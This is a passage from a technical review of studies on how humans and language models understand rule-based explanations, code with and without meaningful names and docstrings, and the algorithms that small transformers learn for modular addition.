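To test their proposal, Ai and colleagues invented the Island Game, a disguised version of noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) with islands and resources in place of rows, columns and diagonals. They disguised the game after three trials with the original showed no consistent effect, probably in part because the adults already knew how to play. A program learned rules for winning in one, two or three of the player's own moves. The rule for two moves is to create two pairs while leaving the opponent with none, where a pair is two marks in a line whose third place is empty. The opponent can block only one pair, so the player wins with the other. The rule for three moves requires the player to look ahead to a position where the rule for two moves applies.

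The main analysis covered 58 online workers whose initial performance was near the average. They all practised on nine positions and learned which moves were right. Half of them also received explanations in words and pictures, which the researchers had derived from the program. The workers then chose moves in 15 new positions, with these results:

| Type of position | Effect of the explanations |
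|---|---|
| Win in one move | None observed |
| Win in two moves | Better performance (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | Worse performance (p = 0.005) |

Ai and colleagues use the cognitive window to explain all three results. For a win in one move, applying the program's rule takes at least as much effort as looking for the winning move. The rule for two moves saves effort because a player can count pairs instead of imagining the opponent's replies. The rule for three moves expands to seven clauses, too many for people to take in, and they may have learned only part of it.

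The harm is the more important finding because it means a short, correct description can be worse than none. The evidence for the window is weaker. Ai and colleagues used players' written answers from the same experiment to estimate how many clauses people could handle, so the seven-clause result was not an independent test. The benefit for two-move wins would not remain statistically significant after a strict correction for testing three types of position. An accompanying experiment with students showed no clear effect, but the analysis included only nine students, only two of whom received no explanations.

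The explanations helped people choose moves, but their written answers suggest that most of them still could not state the rule. Online workers described their strategy for selected moves, and the researchers graded the descriptions. For wins in two moves, workers who had seen the explanations gave a high-quality description for 2 of 37 moves, and those who had not seen them did so for 1 of 33. For wins in three moves, nobody in either group gave one.

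### Lines, terms and new concepts

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) varied one kind of complexity at a time. They kept the explanations on the screen, so participants didn't have to remember them as Ai and colleagues' participants did. The explanations were sets of rules for recommending food or medicine to aliens, so that nobody could rely on what they already knew. For example, a rule might recommend dairy or vegetables if an alien is calm, or if it is grumpy and the day is rainy.

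The researchers recruited 900 online workers for six experiments and analysed responses from the 367 who passed the practice questions. For simulation questions, participants had to give a recommendation that fitted the rules. For verification questions, they judged whether a given recommendation fitted the rules. For counterfactual questions, they judged whether changing one fact about the alien would change the answer.

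The table shows how many seconds each kind of complexity added to a correct answer:

| Change to the explanation | Medicine | Food |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more term in each recommendation | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more new concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Giving the new concepts names and separate definitions | 13.0 | 7.9 |
| One more repetition of each condition | 1.9 | 0.9 |

A new concept was a combination of conditions that occurred more than once in the rules. Adding one cost readers about as much time as adding five lines. Both effects of new concepts were statistically significant in both versions. After a correction for the number of tests, the effects of lines and terms were significant only for medicine, and the effect of repetition for neither. (The paper's prose says that lines and terms mattered for food and not medicine, but its p-values show the reverse.)

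None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues think the difficulty showed up as extra time because they had told participants to put accuracy before speed. Their longest explanation also had only ten lines. They cite a 2017 study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people predicted a model's house price estimates less accurately when its explanation was longer.

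Readers were faster when the rules spelled out a repeated combination of conditions every time than when the rules defined it once and gave it a name. Lage and colleagues had expected naming to help, and programmers normally name a combination they use twice. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier study by the same group, found that naming the concepts slowed readers by 12 to 15 seconds and that readers liked the named versions less.

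One possible reason is that a reader has to find the definition, work out whether it applies, and then return to the rule with the result. Each concept occurred only twice, and every question concerned a different alien, so readers had little chance to benefit from learning the concepts. An abstraction that appears in 50 programs might be worth learning. Muggleton and colleagues' invented predicate also had the advantage of a familiar meaning, "parent".

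In the experiments on explanation size, people also took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer counterfactual questions than simulation questions, and they got more of the counterfactual questions wrong. This is some evidence that being able to work out an output does not make it easy to predict the effect of a change.

### Finding a rule plausible

Lage and colleagues' participants also rated how easy each explanation was to use, and generally preferred the ones that took less time. People's preferences differ when they judge whether a rule is convincing. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) distinguishes comprehensibility from plausibility. A rule is more comprehensible if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, and more plausible if they are more likely to accept it. For example, a rule that the temperature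 rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones is easy to apply, but few people would believe it.

In five experiments, they collected nearly 3,000 judgments from 390 online workers on 158 pairs of rules about traffic accidents, the quality of life in cities, film ratings and poisonous mushrooms. Each pair had a shorter and a longer rule that covered a similar number of cases, and participants said which was more plausible. The researchers chose topics that most people understand but cannot judge reliably, and told participants that they did not have to check whether the rules were true.

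People showed no sign of preferring shorter rules. In two of the four subject areas, they weakly preferred longer ones. Fürnkranz and colleagues relate this to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. An extra condition can make a rule sound better informed without making it more accurate.

The experiment did not measure whether people could use the rules, so it doesn't contradict the finding that longer explanations take more time. It does show a problem with asking readers whether an explanation of a network is good. They may say yes because it sounds convincing, so a researcher who wants to know whether they understand it has to test what they can do with it.

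### Ordinary code

Software engineers have looked for measurements of code that would predict how well programmers understand it. In *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability*, Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues (2019) tested 50 students and 13 professional developers on 50 pieces of Java code. They recorded whether participants thought they understood the code, how well they answered questions about it, and how long they took. They compared these results with 121 measurements of the code, its documentation and the developers. None of the measurements, including standard measures of readability and complexity, captured understandability. Models that combined several measurements did somewhat better but were still far too inaccurate for practical use.

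Other researchers had already reanalysed data from the team's first study, in which 46 participants each read eight pieces of code. Using different statistical models, they found small but significant correlations between understanding and some features of the code's syntax and documentation. Their model was only slightly able to distinguish understandable code from the rest. The two groups disagree about whether any correlation is detectable, but neither found a measurement that could replace testing code with readers.

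This relationship is much weaker than the one Feldman found, perhaps because ordinary code varies in so many other ways. Feldman's formulas all used the same few features, and nobody knew anything about the amoebas beforehand. In Java, one programmer may immediately recognise a pattern that another has never seen.

*Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) brings together earlier experiments in which people predicted the output of code. These include a study of code complexity with 208 participants and a study of "atoms of confusion", small patterns that programmers tend to misread, with 73 participants.

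### Programs taken from networks

None of these experiments used a program or circuit from a neural network. A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study in which people read programs extracted from networks, though studies of circuits were not searched for separately. The closest work was *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025), which trains simpler models to imitate networks that choose actions, then translates those models into a common language. It scores the resulting programs with measurements meant to stand in for simulatability. Following the researcher Zachary Lipton, it distinguishes the effort of working out a single action from that of reading the whole program. These can differ greatly for a decision tree, because a reader follows only one branch to find an action. The study had no human readers, and the results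 for Java are a reason to be cautious about such substitutes.

The existing experiments are most relevant to small extracted programs. The programs that Michaud and colleagues extracted from recurrent networks are often about as long as those that students and online workers read in the experiments. Lage and colleagues' results suggest that, for these programs, the number of lines will matter less than the number of unfamiliar concepts. The four-line RASP program for nested brackets should therefore be harder to understand than its length implies, because it contains an unfamiliar learned function.

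Extrapolating to larger descriptions is riskier. Results for ten lines of rules are weak evidence about a dictionary of 25,000 features or a model that uses 205 subcomponents for each token. The participants also spent minutes on each description, while Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each circuit. Experts with that much time might learn concepts that would overwhelm an online worker. In the simulatability tests, the description was always correct, so readers never had to detect a mismatch between the description and the system.

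In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026), Nguyen and colleagues asked 50 computer science students to predict the outputs of 20 functions, all shorter than 15 lines, at several levels of obfuscation. The obfuscation changed each function's text but not its behaviour. This design would suit extracted programs. Michaud and colleagues' two programs for the sum of the last five inputs already behave identically but have different text, so researchers could give each to a different group of readers.

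Anyone who can add and subtract could predict the outputs of either program, so the test should include another task, such as changing the program to sum only the last four inputs. In the normalised program, readers would delete e from the output line. In the other, they would replace the output line with b − e + 11, which is just as short, but they would first have to work out what b and e contain.

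## What names and docstrings add

Adding the line "b − e + 11 is the sum of the last four inputs" to the unnormalised program for the five-input sum would help a reader change it much faster. Ordinary software contains a lot of such annotation. *Reproducing, Extending, and Analyzing Naming Experiments* (Alpern, Lazer and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that variable and function names make up about a third of the tokens and two-thirds of the characters in large open-source projects. A search for the shortest program would cut every name to a letter or a number. How much a reader loses depends on who they are and what they are trying to do.

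### Compressing first and documenting afterwards

The most direct measurement of this loss comes from *LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023), which tested a system that repeatedly compresses programs and documents the result. The tests used three kinds of task. REGEX tasks edit strings, for example by replacing vowels with another letter. CLEVR tasks require reasoning about scenes of simple objects, and LOGO tasks draw figures by moving a "turtle" that leaves a line behind it.

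LILO first solves tasks. Codex, an OpenAI language model for code, receives a list of the library's functions, some solved tasks with their programs, and an English description of a new task. It proposes programs, and LILO runs them and keeps those that solve the task. LILO also has a slower search that systematically tries combinations of library functions.

The second step is to compress the solutions. A program called Stitch looks for a piece of code that recurs in many of them and turns it into a function f, choosing the f that minimises

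|f| + Σ |program rewritten with f|

where the bars stand for length and the sum covers all the solved programs. This resembles the MDL formula, with the new function in place of the hypothesis and the solved programs in place of the data. Unlike MDL, it allows no errors, because each rewritten program must still do exactly what the original did.

Suppose ten programs contain this expression, which matches any vowel:

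(or 'a' (or 'e' (or 'i' (or 'o' 'u'))))

If we count each letter and each "or" as one symbol, the expression has nine symbols, and ten copies take 90. Stitch can define it once in nine symbols and put a one-symbol reference in each program, for a total of 19. If only one program used the expression, the definition and reference would take ten symbols, one more than writing the expression directly. Stitch extracted this expression from LILO's solutions and labelled it fn_42.

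In the third step, documentation, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 receives each function with examples of its use and writes a name and docstring for it. It named fn_42 "vowel_regex" (a regex, or regular expression, is a pattern that matches strings). The docstring lists the five letters, so a reader can see that "y" does not count. The model documents the functions one after another in the same conversation, so later names can build on earlier ones. For example, it chose the name "replace_consonant_with_substring" for a function that uses "not vowel_regex". The name omits a restriction, since according to its docstring the function replaces a consonant only at the beginning of a string.

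The documenting model was given task descriptions, which it would not have for a program from a neural network. Each example of use came with one, such as "if there is vowel replace that with s", so the word "vowel" appeared next to fn_42 in the input the model used to name the function. Nobody has written such descriptions for the variables in a program that MIPS extracts.

### How much the documentation recovered

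To separate the effects of compression and documentation, Grand and colleagues ran versions of the system without the slower search. The table gives the mean percentage of new tasks that each version solved over three runs, with the standard deviation in brackets:

| Version | REGEX | CLEVR | LOGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No library | 76.13 (12.04) | 88.67 (1.48) | 32.13 (8.07) |
| Compressed library without names | 53.20 (5.38) | 85.76 (9.72) | 21.02 (20.88) |
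| Compressed library with names and docstrings | 62.93 (1.50) | 88.03 (8.26) | 21.02 (9.46) |

On REGEX, the unnamed library lowered the mean by 22.93 percentage points, and documentation recovered 9.73 points, about two-fifths of the loss. (The paper gives the loss as 30.60, but that compares the best run of each version, while its figures for CLEVR and LOGO compare means.) On CLEVR, the loss and the recovery were both under three points, small compared with the variation between runs. On LOGO, documentation recovered nothing. Three runs are too few to estimate any of these effects precisely, especially on LOGO, where one version's standard deviation is as large as its mean.

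Grand and colleagues noticed that the language model had trouble using the unnamed functions in the right places. They suggest that rewriting the example programs with labels like fn_42 obfuscated them. But missing names cannot be the whole explanation, because Codex's mean was lower with even the documented library than with no library on all three kinds of task. Perhaps an unfamiliar function takes effort to use even when its docstring is good, just as new concepts took effort for the readers in Lage and colleagues' study.

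The full system, with documentation and the slower search, solved 77.07% of REGEX tasks, 96.76% of CLEVR tasks and 48.95% of LOGO tasks, with standard deviations of 14.14, 3.12 and 22.15. Codex with the slower search and no library solved 76.60%, 96.44% and 37.84%. The documented library therefore made almost no difference, except possibly on LOGO, where the runs varied most.

Another experiment helps explain what the unnamed functions lacked. Grand and colleagues froze each finished library and ran the slower search alone on the test tasks, without English descriptions. This search does not use function names. With only the original primitives, it solved 22.00% of REGEX tasks, 29.13% of CLEVR tasks and 0.90% of LOGO tasks. With the compressed library that Codex had used without names, it solved 50.73%, 93.85% and 30.63%. The functions therefore contained useful computations, which the search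 could exploit by trying them blindly, but on REGEX they hindered the language model because it had to determine when each one was appropriate.

The reader in these experiments was a language model. Grand and colleagues also describe the documented library as more readable for people, and anyone who compares fn_42 with vowel_regex will probably agree. But they measured how many tasks the system solved, not what people understood. Codex is also old, and a newer model might work out what fn_42 does from its code alone.

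### Whether newer models still depend on names

Newer models still depend on names when they have to say what a program is for. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) asked four language models to summarise code with its original names and again with those names replaced. GPT-4o recognised a Minesweeper program from the version with the original names and described how a player wins. After the names were replaced, it described updates to a grid line by line and never identified the game.

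They compared two collections of code. One consists of classes (groups of related functions) with descriptive names, and the other of solutions to programming-contest problems, whose variables typically have names one or two letters long. GPT-4o scored the summaries from 0 to 100:

| Model | Classes: original names | Classes: names replaced | Contest code: original names | Contest code: names replaced |
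|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3 | 58.7 | 73.4 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87.2 | 72.1 | 87.7 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 87.7 | 76.7 | 83.6 | 78.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.2 | 66.4 | 77.5 | 78.2 |

Contest code usually implements an algorithm that a model can recognise from its structure. For example, one function compares characters at opposite ends of a string and writes the smaller one into both places. The models correctly described it as making a palindrome, whatever its variables were called. The rules of Minesweeper are harder to recognise from a program's structure because they are conventions of a particular game.

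Replacing names also mostly lowered models' accuracy at predicting a program's output, even though the output does not depend on the names. On contest code, Llama 4 Maverick was right 80.2% of the time with the original names, 65.3% with placeholders such as "var1", and 56.4% with strings of similar-looking characters. DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell only from 99.3% to 98.6% with placeholders. The similar-looking strings are hard to tell apart, so part of Llama's larger drop with them may be due to confusion between variables rather than the loss of meaning.

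Memory explains some of the rest. Le and colleagues changed each program's input so that the correct output changed, then counted how often a model still gave the old one. Llama 4 Maverick did so for nine contest programs with their original names, five with the similar-looking strings, and three with misleading names. Familiar names apparently helped it recall answers from its training, and such recall could be mistaken for an ability to simulate the program.

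Misleading names can lower a model's accuracy more than meaningless ones. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* tested seven small open models on the output-prediction tasks that Nguyen's group had given to 50 students. The two strongest models reason step by step before they answer. One of them, a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, was right 63.8% of the time with the original names, 64.2% with meaningless ones and 51.8% with plausible but misleading ones. The other, SmolLM3, scored 45.0%, 44.0% and 34.2%. The remaining five models were wrong so often on the original code that their results show little about the effect of names.

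In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) gave functions the names of other, randomly chosen functions and left the rest of the code unchanged. The models' outputs often moved towards what the false names suggested. Neither changes to the prompt nor additional training removed the effect, although it was smaller on a task where models could find the answer in the nearby code. The main models were fairly old, including GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini.

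*Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) is a case study of Claude Opus 4.6, the most recent model in any of these studies. When the model turned obfuscated code back into readable code, it kept names that were wrong but plausible. A case study cannot establish how often this happens, and none of the studies covers the strongest models now available. But the result is a reason not to assume that better models will detect when a name contradicts the code. If one model documents a library and another uses it, an error in a name may pass from the first to the second.

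### Experiments on names with people

People do not always benefit from names as much as programmers expect. Muggleton and colleagues' named predicates, described above, helped mainly when the other names were meaningless. The review *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (2022) describes an experiment in which professional C# developers found a defect in a piece of code faster when the names were whole words than when they were single letters or abbreviations. However, Alpern and colleagues report conflicting findings on whether abbreviations make code harder to understand, and cite work showing that even single-letter names can convey meaning.

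Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) found in *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* that students were only slightly less accurate when meaningless names replaced the original ones. Students gave the right output 40.46% of the time for the original code. Their accuracy was 1.78 percentage points lower with meaningless names and 2.44 points lower with misleading ones. Rearranging the order in which the code runs lowered it by 6.31 points, and also removing the names lowered it by 9.37 points in total. Each condition received roughly 120 answers, so 1.78 points is about two answers. The effect on time was clearer, as students averaged 140 seconds on the original code and about a minute more on the obfuscated versions.

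This experiment probably understates the value of names. Nguyen and colleagues renamed the function "myFunct" in every version except the misleading one, so that a name like "bubblesort" would not give away the answer. Even students who saw the "original" code were therefore missing its most informative name. The students also had to predict outputs, which requires only simulating the program. Results for language models suggest that names matter more when a reader wants to know a program's purpose.

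Experience may protect people from misleading names. In the same data, accuracy fell from 34.21% to 26.32% among beginners when the names were misleading, but rose from 40.48% to 55.56% among the most experienced students. These groups were small, so the rise could be due to chance. Misleading names seem unlikely to help anyone, except perhaps by making careful readers ignore names.

Software security offers a closer comparison to reading a program extracted from a network. A compiler usually discards names when it turns source code into machine code. A decompiler reconstructs readable code, but has to fill in labels such as a1 and a2. Researchers have trained models to predict better names and types (a type is the kind of value a variable holds). *A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations* (Yang, Grandel and colleagues, 2025) tested one such model, DIRTY, with 40 people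 who had experience analysing machine code, most of them students.

Each participant answered two questions about each of four functions. For each function, the researchers randomly chose whether the participant saw the ordinary decompiled code or the version with DIRTY's names and types. The annotations had no statistically significant effect on correctness or speed. People took about 26 seconds longer on average with them, but the standard error was 17 seconds, so the difference could easily be chance. An average effect can also be close to zero when annotations help on some questions and hurt on others.

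DIRTY's names and types clearly hurt readers on one question, about a function that visits every node of a tree and calls another function at each one. It has three arguments: the tree, the function to call, and some extra information. DIRTY named the third argument "cmp" and gave it a type for comparison functions, and gave the second the uninformative name "e". But the code calls e and passes cmp to it, so e is the function and cmp is the extra information. Almost everyone who saw the ordinary decompiled version matched the arguments correctly, helped by the decompiler having given the second argument the right type. Nearly half of those who saw DIRTY's version got it wrong.

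Participants who answered correctly generally said they had looked at how the code used each argument, while those who answered incorrectly had mostly relied on the names and types. Across the whole experiment, participants who gave wrong answers also tended to rate DIRTY's types as more helpful than those who gave right answers did. Participants strongly preferred DIRTY's names to the decompiler's, but their ratings of the names did not predict whether they would answer correctly. Yang and colleagues also found that common measures of similarity between generated names and the programmers' original ones did not track comprehension.

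Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026), in *Decompiling the Synergy*, gave 24 novices and 24 experts more time and a more realistic problem. Each participant analysed two programs, one with help from a language model, to work out how to read a secret file. The model could summarise functions, suggest names and write comments. Participants then wrote up their findings, and the researchers scored their understanding from 0 to 8.

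People who wrote more names, types and comments themselves tended to understand the program better, but the number of annotations the language model wrote did not correlate with understanding. A person who writes a good name has usually worked out what the function does first, so the name may be a result of understanding rather than a cause. Someone can press a button to rename a function without understanding it, so the missing correlation does not show that the model's annotations were worse.

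The names were often accurate. For functions that implement well-known algorithms, the model's names were right 85% of the time and people's 66%. (Basque and colleagues call this difference significant but print p = 0.4, which may be a misprint.) For other functions, the model's names were right 57% of the time and people's 65%, with no significant difference. Standard algorithms, like Le and colleagues' contest code, are easy for a model to recognise from their structure, but a program extracted from a network may well contain procedures that nobody has named before.

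Novices' scores rose about twice as fast per minute with the model's help as without it, while experts gained little. Since the model also wrote summaries and identified known algorithms, the experiment can't show how much of the novices' gain came from names or comments.

### Names that create an appearance of understanding

The participants who trusted "cmp" thought they understood a function when they had only read its label. Programmers can mislead themselves in the same way. *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (McDermott, 1976) criticised AI researchers for using "wishful mnemonics", names that describe what a programmer hopes a piece of code will do. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023), McDermott gives the example of a researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND. He says the researcher should call it G0034 instead and see whether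 they can still convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding.

*Truly Part of You*, an essay about the same problem, describes another of McDermott's examples. An AI program stores the fact that happiness is a state of mind as a link between two symbols, HAPPINESS and STATE-OF-MIND. If we rename the second symbol G1073, the program contains

IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073)

and behaves exactly as before. It no longer looks as if it knows anything about states of mind, because the symbol had nothing inside it except its English name.

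McDermott's test gives a different result for vowel_regex. If we change the name back to fn_42, a reader can still look up the definition, see the five letters and work out the name again. The normalised program for the five-input sum also passes, since its variables never had names more informative than a to e. In both cases, a name or docstring saves the reader from working out something they could have found in the program themselves, whereas no amount of studying the program would lead a reader to the name HAPPINESS.

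But a name can fail the test without being empty. The C# developers found defects more slowly without whole-word names, even though the code did the same thing. If someone cannot understand a program once its names are removed, the names may have been misleading, or the code may be difficult. Sharkey's criterion for labels, that they lead to correct predictions, can distinguish these cases.

In a 2022 online essay, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth applied this objection to models written in logic or probability, which many people regard as more interpretable than neural networks. In a textbook example, the season affects both the chance of rain and the use of a sprinkler, and either rain or the sprinkler can make the pavement wet. Wentworth argued that the model's calculations do not depend on words like "rain", and that a reader who saw random strings in their place would find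 it much harder to tell what the model is about. That reader would have to work out which thing in the world each variable stands for, as researchers try to do with the parts of a neural network.

One reply is that a learned program can have a readable structure even if its variables have no names, because people who design systems that learn programs usually restrict them to parts that make sense to a person. A program that draws handwritten characters stroke by stroke is an example. The same person cited the Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan and a simulator of epidemics as large symbolic models that are far easier to interpret than neural networks, even if no individual understands all of them.

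Another participant was less optimistic about programs that a computer learns. The people who wrote the game engine named its parts as they went. A learned model of the whole world might be a billion times more complicated than a program for handwriting, and it is unclear how anyone could automatically attach English labels to something like a physicist's intuitions about mathematics. On this view, learned programs might still be easier to interpret than neural networks, but not easy enough.

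Le and colleagues' results fit both sides of this exchange. Readers can often identify a recognisable algorithm from the code's structure alone, but they may need names to see that code represents something outside the program, such as the rules of a game. LILO partly addresses the worry about labels by showing that a language model can name learned functions automatically. But LILO's functions are small, people chose its primitives, its task descriptions already supplied many of the relevant words, and it made mistakes.

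### Checking a docstring against the code

LILO's library for LOGO illustrates three problems with documentation. Both fn_27 and fn_34 draw polygons, but the language model named them for how they work, by repeatedly moving and turning the turtle, and not for the shapes they produce. It correctly noted that fn_27 increases an angle on each repetition, but then carried this idea over to later functions. The docstring of fn_31 leaves unclear which angle changes, and the documentation of fn_34 describes a length as doubling when it stays constant.

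The error in fn_34 is the easiest to catch. If the first line has length 1, doubling would give lines of length 1, 2, 4 and 8. A single run of the function shows that all the lines are the same length, which refutes the docstring. The general method is to turn each statement in a docstring into a prediction about what the code will do, and then run the code. The program's names cannot affect the result.

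One failed run shows that a function doesn't match its docstring, but successful runs prove that it does only if they cover every possible input, which is feasible when there are few inputs, as with the ten-bit adder. Someone can run vowel_regex on all 26 letters to confirm that it matches only the five in its docstring. For a function that accepts any string, someone would have to translate the English docstring into a formal postcondition without changing its meaning, then prove that the function satisfies it.

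Running fn_31 would not reveal that its docstring is ambiguous, because an ambiguous docstring gives no definite prediction to compare with the output. One way to find ambiguity is to give several people the docstring without the code and ask them to predict the output for the same input. If they disagree because they had different angles in mind, the docstring needs rewriting. Language models could replace some of these readers, though people and models may find different statements ambiguous.

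The name of fn_27 would pass both checks, because the function does move and turn the turtle in a loop, and readers would probably agree on what that means. But they wouldn't learn from the name that the function draws a polygon. To find out whether a description is useful, researchers have to ask readers to use it for a task, such as choosing the right function for drawing a hexagon.

Some statements also concern more than one function. According to its docstring, vowel_regex is used by other functions to identify and modify words. Running vowel_regex alone can't confirm this, so a checker has to look at where the rest of the library uses it. The statement may become false when LILO rebuilds its library in the next round, even if the definition of a vowel stays the same.

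Grand and colleagues suggest that future systems could generate several versions of a docstring and compare them, or have a language model verify its own statements. Comparing versions would catch mistakes the model makes only occasionally, but it would be less effective against the error in fn_34, because a model given the same earlier docstring each time may repeat the same error. Documenting each function in a separate conversation would avoid this, but it would lose the consistent naming that let replace_consonant_with_substring build on vowel_regex. If a model checks the names and docstrings by reading the code, the names themselves could also mislead it. A simple precaution, based on McDermott's test, is to change the names back to labels like fn_34 before giving the model the code.

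## Levels of abstraction and concepts the reader lacks

A neural network, like LILO's polygon-drawing function fn_27, has several correct descriptions that answer different questions, and the shortest one may not answer the reader's question.

### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which people can describe an information-processing machine. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi apply these levels to neural networks. The computational level covers what problem the machine solves and why its strategy suits that problem. The algorithmic level covers the steps the machine takes and how it represents its inputs and outputs. The implementation level covers how the machine physically carries out those steps, which for a network means multiplications with particular weights and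 the chips that perform them.

The two versions of Euclid's algorithm agree at the first level and differ at the second. Running one version on a laptop and then with pencil and paper changes only the third, the implementation level. A complete description at one level therefore does not determine the levels below it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that researchers already know essentially everything about networks at the implementation level but lack descriptions at the other two levels.

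### Three descriptions of one network

Addition modulo 113 works like addition on a clock with 113 hours, numbered from 0 to 112. The sum of 100 and 20 is 7, because 120 goes past 113 and leaves 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and it eventually got nearly all the other pairs right too. In Python, its behaviour is

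(a + b) % 113

which takes 13 characters. The network has about 227,000 weights. At 32 bits each, they take up over 80 times as much space as a plain list of all 12,769 answers.

Nanda and colleagues found that the network uses this algorithm:

1. Place each number n on a circle at the angle wn, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. The network stores the point's coordinates, cos(wn) and sin(wn).
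2. Combine the coordinates for a and b into the coordinates of the point for a + b:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. Give each possible answer c a score, which is highest when c is at the same angle as a + b:

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

4. Add up the scores from five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and choose the answer with the highest total.

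The angles are easiest to follow with a frequency of 1. The number 100 is then at 318.6° and 20 is at 63.7°. The angles add up to 382.3°, which is a full turn plus 22.3°, and 22.3° is the position of 7.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the network as doing this clock-like addition on several circles at once. On a single circle, the right answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998, so a little noise could reverse their order. But each circle arranges the numbers differently, so an answer close to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on another. If all five circles counted equally, the right answer would total 5 and no wrong answer would total more than 2.6.

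Each description lets a reader answer different questions:

| Question | (a + b) % 113 | Trigonometric algorithm | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the answer for 100 and 20? | 7, by mental arithmetic | 7, with a calculator | 7, after running the network |
| What happens if someone removes frequency 42? | No answer | The error rises | The exact rise, after running the altered network |
| Which wrong answer scores second? | No answer | Depends on how much each circle counts | The exact answer, after running the network |
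| What happens if someone rounds one weight? | No answer | No answer | The exact change, after running the altered network |

Nanda and colleagues tested the prediction in the second row. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output scores raised its error considerably, while removing all the other frequencies lowered it. A sum of five cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in the scores.

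The algorithm also describes the network at times when the Python expression doesn't. Early in training, the network memorised the pairs it had seen. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training data, it gradually built the trigonometric algorithm, but its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low because the memorised answers interfered. At that stage, "(a + b) % 113" would have described its behaviour poorly, but Nanda and colleagues could still measure the algorithm's progress by keeping or removing the five frequencies.

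Someone who has only the expression might wrongly imagine that the network adds the numbers and then subtracts 113 if the total is too large. A program could reasonably work that way, but the network never computes 120 on the way to 7. Using MDL won't correct this mistake if the data are only the network's answers, since the expression reproduces them in 13 characters. If the data also include the network's activations, the expression leaves nearly all of them unexplained, and the longer algorithm can make the total description shorter.

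### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed that networks can learn different algorithms for the same task. They trained small transformers to add modulo 59. Some used the algorithm above, which the researchers call the Clock. When they fixed the attention layer to always give both numbers equal weight, the network learned another algorithm, the Pizza.

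The Pizza algorithm also places the numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between them. On a clock face, the midpoint of 12 and 4 lies towards 2, and doubling 2 gives the correct sum, 4. The midpoint of 10 and 6 lies towards 8, and doubling 8 gives 16, which is also 4 on the clock. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by working out which slice of the disc the midpoint is in.

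The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 11 and 5 is the centre of the clock, but so is the midpoint of 10 and 4, which have a different sum. The formulas for the scores show the same weakness:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and it shrinks to zero as a and b approach opposite positions. Trained networks compensate by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

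Both kinds of network gave the right answer for every pair, so no one could tell from the outputs which algorithm a network used. But when Zhong and colleagues left the Pizza network with only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely at particular differences between a and b. The Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. With three circles, the Pizza network reached 91.4% and the Clock network 100%. A reader can predict this pattern of errors from the algorithm, but not from "(a + b) % 59" alone.

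The same short expression describes the behaviour of all the networks, but most of them used neither algorithm, at least in a pure form. Of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly, only 34.31% passed Zhong and colleagues' strict test for arranging the numbers in circles. For transformers with two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for future study.

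An algorithm can also recur in a very different network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that learned to add using pictures instead of number symbols. There are also levels of description besides Marr's three. The frequencies above come from Fourier analysis, which describes something as a sum of waves. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) treats this approach as elegant but specific to modular addition, and proposes a more general algorithm. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), the general algorithm represents each item as an operation, such as rotating a circle or rearranging a list, and combines items by doing one operation after another. Someone who studies several tasks might prefer this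 description, but repairing the modulo-113 network would still require knowing the five frequencies.

### Intermediate steps that help and mislead

Step 2 of the trigonometric algorithm introduces an abstraction, the point for a + b. Without it, the score on one circle is a single line:

score(c) = [cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)] cos(wc) + [sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)] sin(wc)

If we name the two brackets, it becomes three:

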